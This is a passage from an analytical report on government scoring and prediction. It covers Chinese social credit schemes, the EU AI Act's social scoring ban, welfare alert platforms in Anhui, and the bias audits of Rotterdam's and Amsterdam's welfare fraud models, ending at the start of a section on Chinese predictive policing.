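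Zhang applies two principles of administrative law to prediction itself. The first, due process, requires an agency to tell people what it intends to decide and why, hear their reply and let them speak to a human being. Since statistics can only suggest what may be true of a person, an official must also find evidence that it is true. The second, proportionality, requires a measure to serve a proper purpose, do no more harm than necessary and bring benefits that outweigh the harm. Zhang also objects to profiling on moral grounds because it treats people as if they could not depart from the pattern of their group.

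The demand for evidence works well when a model points to something that has already happened, such as hidden income, because an official can check the accounts. It protects people less when the model forecasts a future act, unless "evidence" means that the agency must wait until the person has acted.

In *智慧政府資料驅動決策的法治挑戰*, published by Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, Wen-Tsong Chiou (2025) doubts that principles like proportionality can contain prediction by AI. He distinguishes this from AI that imitates the way lawyers apply existing rules to facts. He thinks governments could use the latter lawfully if a statute permits it, if it performs as well as an official and if people can still take their case to a human in the end.

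The other kind searches data for correlations, and each new one offers another reason to intervene in people's lives. In Chiou's example, a bank finds that customers who buy stick-on protectors are more likely to repay their loans. This gives the bank a new reason to refuse everyone who has never bought one. Similarly, if a model found that certain traits correlated with violence on trains, a legislature could cite the finding to ban people "likely to be violent" from the metro, and the same software could then enforce the ban at the ticket gates.

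Such a ban could pass the usual legal tests. A ban based on an accurate model serves safety, so it is not arbitrary. If the traits have no obvious link to race or sex, anti-discrimination law may not stop it either. Chiou therefore thinks the real danger is control that looks reasonable. In the earlier worked example, a city could defend watching everyone on the fourteen per cent list as a sensible use of its inspectors.

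Explaining the model would help only partly, because people could then game it by buying protectors they do not need. Agencies therefore have a reason to keep criteria secret, unless the criteria concern things people cannot easily change. But a secret criterion works like a law that no legislature has passed. A parole system that secretly rejects everyone with a certain feature has in effect created a rule that nobody with that feature may be released.

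Forbidding officials to act on predictions at all would be hard. Chiou searched Taiwanese laws and central government rules for a phrase meaning "at risk of" and found 2,741 provisions. They let officials detain a suspect who may flee, for example, or suspend trading in a share that may disrupt the market. He rejects outright the use of mere probability to hold someone responsible for a past act, which he thinks should require proof. For other uses of prediction, he wants independent checks of the correlations and public participation in choosing the criteria. His analysis covers only systems that replace an official, while many of the ratings that concern Lin would only advise one.

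### The European ban on social scoring

The European Union has gone further than China and prohibited some scoring outright. The ban is in Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act and has applied since February 2025. It does not bind a Chinese city that scores its own residents, but it provides a test for the practice Lin describes. A system breaks the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is an AI system.
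- It evaluates or classifies people or groups over a certain period of time.
- It does so from their social behaviour, or from personal traits that are known, inferred or predicted.
- The resulting score leads to bad treatment that is either unrelated to the setting the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The first condition excludes much of what Chinese cities do. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not cover Meritown's table of points, however harsh the consequences. It would cover a model that learns its own weights, so the European ban starts to apply at about the point where Lin's warning does.

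Suppose a European city trained such a model on residents' electricity bills, volunteering and job changes. The city would break the ban if a woman's score made her wait longer for medical care, because the data came from a setting unrelated to medicine. It would also break the ban if she lost a place in public housing over two late bills, because the penalty would be out of proportion. Using the score only to offer her debt advice would not break the ban, because the offer does her no harm. A tax office could also use a model of tax records to choose whom to audit, since the Act's preamble protects lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose.

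The cases in between are hard to judge because whether two settings are related is a matter of degree, and a model may find a real statistical link between things that most people would want to keep apart. Rewards raise the same problem as the hospital deposit, since rewarding some people can penalise the rest. The European Commission's guidelines leave much of this to case-by-case assessment, but the European wording covers unfavourable treatment generally, whether or not the person has lost a legal right. Extra inspections could therefore count, whereas the Chinese penalty list places closer supervision among measures that take nothing away.

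Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A model that flagged a man because he was unemployed, in debt and recently divorced would be illegal, but it might be lawful if detectives already had records of him buying explosives and used the model to help assess those records.

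The word "solely" limits this ban much as "only" limits Article 24 in China. A police force could add one relevant fact to the profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. The ban concerns criminal offences, so it does not cover forecasts that someone will miss rent or break a minor local rule. It generally does not cover forecasts of where crime will happen either, as long as they do not single out individuals. The whole Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and some governments might classify watching protesters as national security.

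The Act permits high-risk systems under special rules. These systems include credit scoring and software that decides who qualifies for public benefits. Their makers and users must meet requirements on data quality, records and human oversight. So most of the scoring that Europeans are likely to encounter remains legal if the organisation behind it meets those requirements.

### Whether the ban rests on a mistaken picture of China

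Many people had the Chinese system in mind when the Commission proposed the ban in 2021, though the Act does not mention China. A study for the European Parliament cited the system as a risk, and the press widely described the ban as a way to keep it out of Europe. The first draft covered only public authorities that rated people's "trustworthiness", a term close to the official language of social credit. The final text also covers companies and no longer uses the term.

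Critics of the ban argue that lawmakers were reacting to a national score that never existed. The misunderstanding has lasted even among experts. Cerrina Feroni, vice-president of Italy's data protection authority, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Scoring Systems* that China's system gives each citizen a score and that "low scores" have kept nine million people from buying domestic flights. The flight restrictions come from the court blacklist, not from a score. Later in the article, she acknowledges that no comprehensive system covers the whole country.

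The critics add that the mistake produced a poor rule. They argue that societies have to ration hospital beds, university places and loans, and that scores are often fairer than an official's mood. In their view, a law should therefore address only the risks that AI adds to scoring. They recommend China's practice of publishing catalogues that fix in advance which data an agency may use and for what purpose. Such limits make a model less accurate, because machine learning gets much of its power from data that nobody thought to list.

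The critics are right about the history, but a rule can be sound even if the people who wrote it misunderstood the country that inspired it. The final text does not depend on any belief about China, because it prohibits a kind of treatment that European agencies and companies are as capable of as Chinese ones. The complaint that the text is vague is stronger, because an official who cannot tell which settings are "related" may abandon a useful system or keep a harmful one.

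In November 2021 China joined the other member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, in adopting a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Germany and Italy had proposed the language on social scoring with China in mind. China probably accepted it because its government does not regard its social credit system as social scoring in this sense.

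That position is easy to hold because the recommendation is not binding and does not define social scoring. If social scoring means a single number that governs a person's whole life, China can reject it without changing anything. But if it includes a city's rating of its residents, adding AI to that rating goes against the recommendation. A Chinese scholar who wants to stop this narrower practice can at least quote a text that his own government approved.

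## Field studies of who is scored in China

Most Chinese cities do not score their residents. Chen and Grossklags searched government documents, websites and apps between February and May 2024 and found 56 personal scoring systems, one for the whole province of Hainan and 55 for single cities. China has about 700 cities, so roughly 8 per cent had their own system. Well over half the systems were in four provinces (Zhejiang, Shandong, Jiangsu and Henan), and cities in the west usually had none. Some of the systems barely worked. Those in Hohhot, Anqing and Xianning, for instance, lacked a clear structure or method for calculating scores.

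Other counts differ mainly because researchers counted different things. SCCEI counts 19 cities out of about 330, but it includes only schemes that combine rewards with punishments, and most city scores bring only rewards. Fu and Hou count at least 62 local pilots in *Rating Citizens with China's Social Credit System*, including some that keep lists without scoring anyone. MERICS counts 43 pilot cities and 28 "model" cities, but these tested social credit as a whole, and the model cities relied mainly on blacklists and on "red lists" of people and firms with good records. Treating every pilot city as one that scores people therefore greatly overstates how many do.

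City-wide counts can also miss smaller schemes. *Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* (Szwajnoch, 2025), a dissertation based mainly on central and local policy documents, covers an ecology score for individuals in Lishui, a city in Zhejiang, and a points-based evaluation of the city's teachers. Szwajnoch describes such scores as "solving chosen problems instead of building comprehensive surveillance capabilities". Officials may well have intended that, but teachers scored by their superiors are still under observation.

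### How many residents take part

MERICS found low take-up in its 2021 report, which drew on about 1,450 national and provincial documents from 2003 to 2020 and roughly 1,000 city documents. About 210,000 people in Xiamen had activated their score, or 5 per cent of residents, compared with 1.5 per cent in Wuhu and 15 per cent in Hangzhou. Fewer still used the score regularly. Hangzhou has since reached five million registered users, according to Chen and Grossklags. That is about 40 per cent of residents if the city's population is still roughly what MERICS's figures imply, though people who registered once for a parking discount may never have opened the app again.

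MERICS calls participation fully voluntary, whereas Chen and Grossklags class the scores as compulsory because they are aimed at every adult who lives and works in the city. Both descriptions can be right, because residents don't have to open the app even though they can't opt out of the city's file on them. The file matters more for Lin's warning, because engineers can train a model on data about people who have never looked at their scores.

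*Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025), a dissertation, follows Jiangsu's system from 2004 to the pandemic, largely through official documents and press reports. It shows that a province can keep files on far more people than it scores. Five cities in Jiangsu run points schemes, but by the end of 2020 the provincial credit centre held records on close to 64 million people, in a province of about 85 million. It had 5.6 billion pieces of information on individuals, 56 times as many as five years earlier.

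That is nearly 90 entries per person, but when MERICS looked at what model cities had collected, it found at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. Much of the rest was of poor quality or had nothing to do with credit. An official would learn little from such entries about whether someone keeps promises, though they might still be useful in a predictive model.

### Rongcheng's points

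Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, has one of the best-known scoring systems. According to Econlife (2018), an economics blog, residents start with 1,000 points, lose 5 for a traffic ticket and gain 30 for a heroic act. Grades run from AAA to D, and most people have an A. Drunk driving drops a resident straight to a C. Residents could learn their score at an office in city hall.

Public bodies and private groups both report conduct to the city. In the countryside, this work is largely manual. A reporter for the South China Morning Post visited a Rongcheng village where a local woman kept the residents' files on paper. Villagers lost points for littering or neglecting elderly parents. The village committee gave those with high scores more rice, cooking oil and cash, and praised them on its bulletin boards.

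These accounts explain the rules and rewards but contain little about who gains and who loses. The study of Meritown, the anonymous city with 389 rules, provides better evidence of that. Its researchers, Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, did fieldwork between 2019 and 2022, observed three communities and held more than 100 interviews with residents and officials. They also checked the city's rules against databases of Chinese law.

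They found that existing laws and regulations already covered 66 per cent of the offences. The rest extended the local government's reach into moral and social life. Political conduct made up a quarter of the 71 severe offences that lower a person's grade at once, more than any other category. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning, or taking a complaint to the authorities, which is legal but local officials often discourage it.

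Rural residents faced 28 per cent of the penalties but had only 6 per cent of the opportunities for rewards, while urban residents faced 12 per cent of the penalties and had 48 per cent of the opportunities. A model trained on scores like these could rate rural residents as less reliable partly because they had more ways to lose points under the rules. Heavier patrols distorted the records in a similar way in the example of the two districts.

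The city monitored its own employees more closely than ordinary residents. Employees could lose points for playing cards at work, and they had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion. From 2020 on, they could earn bonus points only by volunteering. Local leaders therefore used scores to discipline government staff as well as to control the public.

Meritown offered discounts on heating bills to residents at the top of the scale, while those at the bottom, with a D, faced police monitoring. The monitoring is the most direct link in these studies between a resident's score and police attention, and it involves no AI or prediction. A city that does this has already taken one of the administrative steps that would turn a rating into surveillance.

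### What a score brings elsewhere

Meritown's penalties are unusual. MERICS, which compared the scores to airline loyalty schemes, reported in 2021 that the central authorities had banned punishments for low scores. The city government of Nanyang, in Henan province, tells residents that a low score is no reason to punish them or deny them basic public services. Nanyang's scores range from 0 to 1,000, and everyone starts at 500. The city does not collect information on religion, genes or illness for the score.

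Most benefits are small. Digital Asia Hub reports that residents of Xiamen and Fuzhou can use their scores at hospitals and tourist sites, or when they borrow books and pay school fees. But rewards can be worth much more to people with little money. Knight describes a pilot in a village in Suining County, northern Jiangsu. The pilot labelled 565 people "trustworthy" and 38 "untrustworthy". The trustworthy villagers gained access to a credit line of 1.8 million yuan at a local bank, free health checks and priority when applying for jobs.

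It is not clear whether the other 38 faced any formal restriction. Even if they did not, they were competing for work against neighbours whom the government had told employers to prefer. The ban on punishing low scores does not cover this kind of harm, which is similar to that of the hospital deposit described earlier.

### Two schemes that met public criticism

Suining had tried a much harsher system a decade earlier. County leaders blamed slow economic growth partly on local customs, and in January 2010 they began collecting data for a score covering every part of life. Residents started with 1,000 points. They lost 35 for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for theft or a traffic offence and 100 for spreading false information. The county planned to use grades based on these scores, from A to D, when it awarded licences, contracts and welfare.

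In March, the county published the first results, with names, addresses and scores, on the front page of a local newspaper. The results listed 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones. Officials were proud enough of the scheme to invite reporters from *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper known for its investigations. The newspaper wrote a scathing article. Other critics compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces issued during their occupation of China.

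Knight found that Suining county responded to public anger by keeping the scheme but dropping some deductions, and that it refused to tell the press which ones. English-language reports often say instead that the county closed the scheme.

Suzhou, a wealthy city in the south of the same province, took a gentler approach with its "Osmanthus Points". Scores go up to 200 and bring benefits such as cheaper public transport. The city originally counted blood donations and hours of volunteering, which was controversial. It also considered penalising people who played video games and letting taxi drivers see passengers' scores before accepting a trip, but seems to have done neither.

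In September 2020, Suzhou introduced a second score, the "civility code", in the phone app that residents used for pandemic health checks. It drew on traffic behaviour and volunteering, and the city planned to add other kinds of conduct. Many people objected online to officials grading their manners, and the city withdrew the code within days.

Suining and Suzhou show that public criticism can restrain a local scheme even without elections or strong courts. But people could object only because both governments had publicized their schemes. If a government used a model to rank residents internally, the public wouldn't know about it and so couldn't object.

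### How digital the scores are

MERICS found that social credit was the least digitised of China's monitoring programmes. Officials in the model cities often used little more than Excel spreadsheets and the messaging app WeChat, and some uploaded their records as pictures. Early pilots had tried to include more data on behaviour, but cities later dropped much of it. Weihai, for example, decided not to count jaywalking or running red lights.

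Knight found similar manual work in Jiangsu, where officials had to enter each permit or penalty twice, once in their own department's system and once in the social credit system. Suzhou's credit office had 13 full-time staff in a city of more than 12 million people. An office of that size could not monitor individual residents without software to automate the work.

As in Zhejiang, forecasting was more advanced for companies. By the end of 2020, Suzhou had more than 100 million pieces of data on 720,000 firms and searched that data for early signs of trouble.

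Some scores for residents may be closer to forecasts than Rongcheng's table of points. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published an analysis that likens the models behind the Xiamen and Fuzhou scores to FICO's, though they use different data. FICO's models predict whether a borrower will repay. The two cities say their scores reflect how well people obey the law and keep promises, which is much less definite than repayment. The cities' models may therefore resemble FICO's in how they weigh data, without the cities having tested whether the scores predict anything.

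These studies don't show whether cities have added AI more recently. Both were published in 2025, but Chen and Grossklags finished collecting data in May 2024, and most of Knight's figures on Jiangsu stop at 2020 or 2021. Plans for AI in policy documents are weak evidence that a city uses it, because cities have often announced more than they built.

### Social credit as an infrastructure for surveillance

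In *Constructing a Data-Driven Society* (2018), Liang, Das and colleagues studied 165 official documents and 275 news reports, most of them from 2014 to 2017, and concluded that China was building an infrastructure for state surveillance. In their account, the state gathers data from public and private sources, combines it on shared platforms, and uses it to score people and decide what they may do.

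Their evidence covered national plans and left out local schemes. They also qualified their conclusion in ways that later accounts sometimes omit. They found that the system dealt mainly with financial and commercial conduct and displayed information such as blacklists without making sophisticated predictions.

Later research supports the part of Lin's warning about combining data, at least in the richest provinces. Jiangsu was the first province to connect its system to the national platform, and by the end of 2020 it had sent the platform 3.5 billion pieces of information. The central government sent back 191 million entries on tax violations and other breaches. Elsewhere the connections were poor. MERICS found that for several types of blacklist, only 10 to 25 per cent of the records reached the central databases.

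The prediction that every citizen would have a score by 2020 was wrong. Government and company data also merged less than Liang and colleagues thought they might. Technology firms won contracts to build data platforms, but the government decided against using their scores and customer data in the official system because it feared a backlash.

The pandemic response is the best evidence for calling social credit an infrastructure. In February 2020, Jiangsu's leaders told officials to use social credit against the virus, and within a month 24 cities and districts had changed their rules. The new rules allowed penalties for refusing to wear a mask or spreading rumours. The province also began adding certain criminal convictions to credit files, which had previously held only administrative records. Officials eased other rules to help struggling businesses, but the episode still shows that the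 function creep Lin fears can happen within weeks.

The fragmentation that slows such changes is partly deliberate. Knight argues that central leaders let local governments experiment separately so that a failure like Suining's embarrasses one county and not the whole country. As a result, neighbouring cities build incompatible databases. In 2022, ten cities agreed to work towards recognising each other's scores. Chen and Grossklags point out that agreements like this could extend social control across the country without anyone creating a single national score.

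Researchers disagree about how hard the central government is pushing cities to score people. Chen and Grossklags examined the published indicators that Beijing uses to rank cities on social credit and found no particular emphasis on personal scores. Knight says the assessors encourage points schemes when they rank cities and choose models for others to follow. They could both be right if the encouragement is informal. An official hoping for promotion would then have a reason to start a scheme that no published rule requires.

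### What researchers cannot see

Most of this evidence comes from documents that governments chose to publish. Chen and Grossklags warn that unpublished rules may shape how the scores work, and that Chinese data laws have made fieldwork harder, especially for foreigners. Interviews like those in Meritown can show how a resident experiences her score, but the neighbourhood worker who reports her rubbish sorting may not know what happens to the record afterwards. Outsiders also cannot test whether Hangzhou's unpublished formula discriminates.

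The police run separate and more secretive databases, and studies of social credit offices provide little information about them. An office could pass its files to the police without changing the app or the published rulebook, so the lack of reports of such transfers is only weak evidence that they do not happen.

Plans are also difficult to judge, because some are dropped and others grow. Suzhou never carried out its idea of penalising gamers, so treating it as fact would have exaggerated what the city was doing. In Hangzhou, only 15 per cent of residents had joined the city's score in 2021, but three million people have registered since, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the scheme then.

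## Welfare algorithms in Anhui and in Europe

Lin's example of useful scoring is a platform that Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, uses to find people on low incomes. Official documents from the province describe alerts and fixed limits, but no score.

### What triggers an alert in Anhui

Twelve provincial departments issued the current rules in February 2024. According to an official explanation, cities must turn government data on household finances into warning indicators and combine them with home visits. A month later, the civil affairs bureau and eleven other city bodies in Huainan, Anhui, published a plan that gives the details for that city.

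Huainan's platform takes in records from the offices for education, employment, housing, health, medical insurance and disaster relief, and from the disabled people's federation. It compares the city's list of low-income residents with those offices' lists of poor students, registered unemployed people, the seriously ill and the severely disabled. Four kinds of event can set off an alert:

- A family's own spending on medical care passes a set amount.
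- A family member of working age dies.
- Someone registers as unemployed.
- The family receives emergency relief after a natural disaster.

Officials check an alert before any aid is paid or ended. If a farmer's hospital bills pass the limit, they first find out whether his family already receives all the aid it is entitled to. If the family gets nothing but may qualify, officials explain the available aid and pass the case to the responsible office. A county committee discusses complicated cases, and a village mutual-aid society can help families who narrowly fail to qualify. If an alert suggests that a family no longer qualifies, officials end the aid once they have confirmed this.

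Fixed rules also determine who qualifies. One category covers families whose medical, education and other essential costs exceeded 60 per cent of their income over the past year. A family's income per person must also be below the city average, and its savings and vehicles must stay within set limits.

Neither the provincial explanation nor the city documents give a total for Anhui. Xuancheng's civil affairs bureau reported in August 2024 that it was monitoring 92,000 people in the city, one of 16 in the province. About 80,000 of them already received one of the two main forms of basic aid. Xuancheng was also adding people whose applications had failed and people who had left the aid rolls within the past two years.

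The national platform covered 58 million people at the end of 2021, according to China Daily's *Platform to preventively safeguard poverty win* (2022), and 80 million by May 2024. Some of this growth is deliberate. In a 2023 notice, Huainan complained that it had identified too few low-income residents and told its districts to raise the number to a reasonable level.

### Fixed limits and their errors

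Huainan's plan mentions no model trained on past cases. This seems to be normal in China. Yao Jianping (2024), a social policy scholar, writes in *从农村贫困监测到低收入人口动态监测预警* that the platforms gather many kinds of data but usually send an alert when a single figure crosses a threshold. In Huizhou, a district in Anhui, the triggers include high medical costs, new or upgraded disability certificates, and accidents or disasters. Yao also says that machine learning is widely used, but the local systems he describes in detail all rely on such triggers.

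Lin's example is therefore closer to Meritown's rulebook than to the predictive models he warns about. It supports his claim that sharing data can help officials find people in need, but it is weak evidence of what AI would add.

Fixed limits also produce errors. Yao reports that alerts based only on medical spending are rarely accurate and create a lot of extra work for local staff. One reason is that a bill that ruins one family may barely affect another, and the platforms often lack the bank and tax records needed to tell the two apart. Yao also identifies the lack of data on WeChat and Alipay payments as a gap. Adding this data would probably make the alerts more accurate but would also let a welfare office see what a family buys.

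Other people never set off an alert. Kuang Yalin and Meng Chunyu (2025), in *从工具理性到价值理性*, surveyed people over 60 in parts of Guizhou, a poor southwestern province, and found that 38.7 per cent left no digital traces such as smartphone use or electronic payments. A system that relies on such traces would miss them, but a neighbourhood worker going door to door might find them.

Kuang and Meng also discuss a platform in another city that took 3,940 applications for the minimum living allowance over about ten months. Only 6.2 per cent, or roughly 244, succeeded. Kuang and Meng suspect that some eligible families did not get the allowance because the welfare and medical insurance offices define poverty differently, so their records do not match. However, the approval rate could also be low because most applicants earned too much.

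### What Beijing asks local governments to do with AI

The 2025 plan that IANS links to Lin's study appears to be the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It covers most of the economy, with only a few lines on government services. It calls for services that identify people's needs precisely and plan ahead for them, and for a much larger role for AI in public governance by 2027. The same section promotes AI for "public security early warning", so one programme covers both finding families in need and anticipating disorder.

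The plan gives local governments a lot of freedom. They must adapt it to local conditions and produce tangible results, but it sets no targets for welfare. It also calls for safeguards against opaque models and algorithmic bias without specifying how to test for either.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, gave more detailed instructions in October 2025 in its *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). It wrote them with the NDRC, which also runs much of the social credit system. The guidelines encourage agencies to use algorithms that "find people for policies", meaning that agencies look for those who qualify instead of waiting for them to apply. The models should only assist staff, and agencies should use measures such as manual review to catch errors.

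Under the guidelines, cities follow their province's requirements, and counties should generally use the models of higher governments instead of building their own. This saves money and may improve quality, but one faulty model could affect every county that uses it. The guidelines concern large models, such as those behind chatbots, so a small program that calculates a risk score for each family might fall outside them.

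For welfare, Kuang and Meng recommend improving on single triggers by training models to predict which families will fall into poverty. One method they suggest is gradient-boosted trees, which Rotterdam used to look for welfare fraud.

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of Anhui's platform. Audits are rare in Europe too. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to give the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports its model, code and training data. France's benefits agency CNAF confirmed to the newsroom that it had never checked its model for bias.

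### Rotterdam's risk score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model, which the city built with the consulting firm Accenture, scored each person using 315 pieces of information, including age, gender, neighbourhood, past relationships, command of Dutch and caseworkers' remarks on physical appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some had to hand over bank statements, and others received home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

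The reporters tested the model by running two copies of the training data through it, one with everyone listed as a man and the other with everyone listed as a woman. Nothing else differed, so any difference in the scores came from gender. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. When the reporters changed language skills instead, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

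Together, the effects made a migrant mother's profile more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man's.

The model was also inaccurate. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50 per cent better than picking people at random, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing". In a random sample, about 21 per cent of recipients had broken a rule. If the city's figure refers to the share of correct flags, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged had broken one.

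Much of the trouble came from the data:

- Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, although a representative sample would have had about 880. Age still influenced the score more than anything else, and being young raised it.
- About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, more than twice the real share. Many were there because of anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.
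- The records counted honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud.
- Many people had a "0" in the field for their language. The city could not explain what this meant, but the model gave these people high scores unusually often.

This strongly supports Lin's claim that poor data and flawed design produce inaccurate and unfair results. But the reporters could not measure how often the model was wrong about each group, because Rotterdam withheld the investigations' outcomes. If women broke the rules more often, an accurate model would also give them higher scores. A higher recorded rate of violations among women might equally mean that the city had investigated them more, as in the example of the two districts.

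Rotterdam paused the model in 2021. According to a story carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results. The city changed the inputs four times but could not remove the bias. Its code included a test for unequal treatment of groups, but the city never used it.

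### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these faults. Its model, Smart Check, screened new welfare applications and was meant to find more real problems with fewer investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a simpler and more transparent design than Rotterdam's. The model used 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's gender or ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to a human investigator, who made the decision.

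The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be flagged wrongly than Dutch citizens, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as likely as those with Western ones. Leaving nationality out of the inputs did not prevent this, because other inputs can be correlated with it. Human caseworkers were biased in a different way, wrongly investigating women more often than men.

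How unfair the model looks depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that the model flagged Dutch applicants on weaker grounds. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly.

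No imperfect model could have equalised all four. Let *b* be the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, *s* the share of those the model catches and *p* the share of its flags that are correct. The share of people with nothing to investigate whom the model flags is then

*s* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

In the data behind the table, *b* was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. Even if *s* and *p* were the same for both groups, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would be flagged about 1.7 times as often as their Dutch counterparts. Better data would make all the errors rarer, but as long as errors remain and the groups differ, someone has to decide which inequality to accept. The values of *b* are uncertain because they come from caseworkers' judgments, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

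To correct the bias, engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave more weight to cases that didn't warrant investigation and less to cases that did. They did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the change unintentionally widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

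Amsterdam then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance of finding a real problem hardly changed. The city announced in November that it was shelving the project.

The excess investigations probably arose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applicants. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Guo and Geige (2025), in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, ask whether such programs can ever be fair.

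One three-month pilot cannot settle that, but it complicates two Chinese proposals. Lin asks for good data and reliable algorithms, and Amsterdam worked hard on both. Mao and Guo want algorithmic decisions to take protected characteristics into account, and Amsterdam used nationality to correct its model. The correction worked on old applications but failed on new ones, so testing only before launch would have missed the failure.

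### How far the Dutch results apply to Anhui

Anhui's fixed limits cannot develop a hidden bias against young people or migrants as Rotterdam's model did. Anyone with the figures can check whether a family spent more than 60 per cent of its income on essential costs. The limits can still be unfair if they are applied to incomplete records, such as those of older people without smartphones.

The Dutch findings would become more relevant if Anhui trained a model on its past welfare decisions. The model would learn from the families that staff had already noticed, and the families they had overlooked would appear in the data as not needing help. Rotterdam had a similar problem, but in Anhui the people harmed would be those the model failed to flag.

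Access to the evidence differs too. Lighthouse Reports obtained its material through public records requests, but European data protection law kept Amsterdam from sharing individual files, so the reporters designed tests that the city ran, and the city returned only totals. This required trust, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results. Still, a Chinese welfare bureau could use the same method to let outsiders test its system without showing them anyone's medical bills.

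The Dutch models also differed in purpose, as they were meant to find people who might be receiving or claiming too much. In practice, Anhui's platform finds both these people and those who receive too little, although Lin presents it as a way to find the second group.

### Help and investigation from the same records

Xuancheng has 18 indicators for people whom the welfare system may have missed and 14 for aid it may be paying wrongly. A death record can be relevant to both, as a reason to offer help if the person was a family's only earner, or to stop payments if the person was receiving aid.

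The effect of a record therefore depends on what officials use it for. In Rotterdam, people with money problems were more than twice as likely to be flagged for investigation as people without them, while in Huainan, a large hospital bill can prompt an official to visit and offer aid.

The two uses also need different thresholds. An office looking for people to help should flag many households, because a false alarm does little harm if it leads only to an offer of help, while a missed family may go without money for food. An office looking for fraud should flag few, so one list with one threshold would serve at least one of these purposes badly.

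The two are hard to separate in practice. Rotterdam defended its model partly as a way to notice changes in people's circumstances before they built up large debts to the city. This is reasonable, since repaying two months of excess benefits is easier than repaying two years. Conversely, an official in Anhui who visits a sick man to offer help may notice an expensive car in the yard and start checking whether the family should receive aid at all.

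Chinese cities first used welfare data systems to check applicants' finances. Shanghai opened a centre for this in 2009, and other cities copied it. In 2014, Wuhan used such checks to remove or reject 10,323 households, which saved about 50 million yuan. Yao explains that the data these systems collected later made it possible to search for families in need. This function creep benefited people, but a government that wanted to cut spending could just as easily shift the emphasis back to checking.

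Some welfare systems also collect information about conduct. A platform in Jiangyan, a district in Jiangsu, monitors more than 20 items, including medical costs, disability, prison sentences and "integrity records". Yao does not say how the integrity records affect a family's aid. Using them to detect false income declarations would be easy to defend, but refusing to help a poor family because of an unrelated breach would not.

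Kuang and Meng would go further to improve the system. They propose scoring how well each low-income family could withstand a crisis and building a "digital portrait" of every household, with technical measures to protect privacy. They also suggest using school performance to adjust education allowances for children whose parents have left to work elsewhere. Depending on how officials wrote the rule, a child who fell behind might receive extra money for tutoring or lose some of the allowance.

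## Police use of AI to predict behaviour in China

In 2017, years before Lin wrote about scoring residents, China's outgoing security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership, on using AI to predict threats to social order. *Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) describes this as the latest stage of a long project to link surveillance equipment across the country with the personal information in public records. Predictive policing is the use of data by police to estimate who will offend or protest, or where.

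A campaign for "smart policing" began the same year. The newsletter netaskari describes it as an attempt to give officers data that they could search, watch live or use for forecasts. The campaign also pushed provincial police forces, which were notorious for keeping separate databases, to digitise and combine them.

In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that do the work. The party now hopes that AI platforms will show its leaders what those agencies know. Rinaldi and Mei call this a workaround rather than a restructuring, and warn that this attempt to remove old vulnerabilities may create new ones.

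A station chief who wants his district to look peaceful could leave a land dispute out of his reports. If headquarters relies on a platform trained on those reports, the forecast will understate the risk of unrest in his district, and nobody will think to phone him and ask. It is more worrying for residents that the security services see scattered records as a problem to solve, because the scattering gives people some accidental protection.

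It is hard to judge how far the police have got, because the evidence varies widely in strength. A patent shows that somebody has designed a system, and a contract shows that a government has paid for one, but neither shows that officers act on the software's output.

### Patents and proposals

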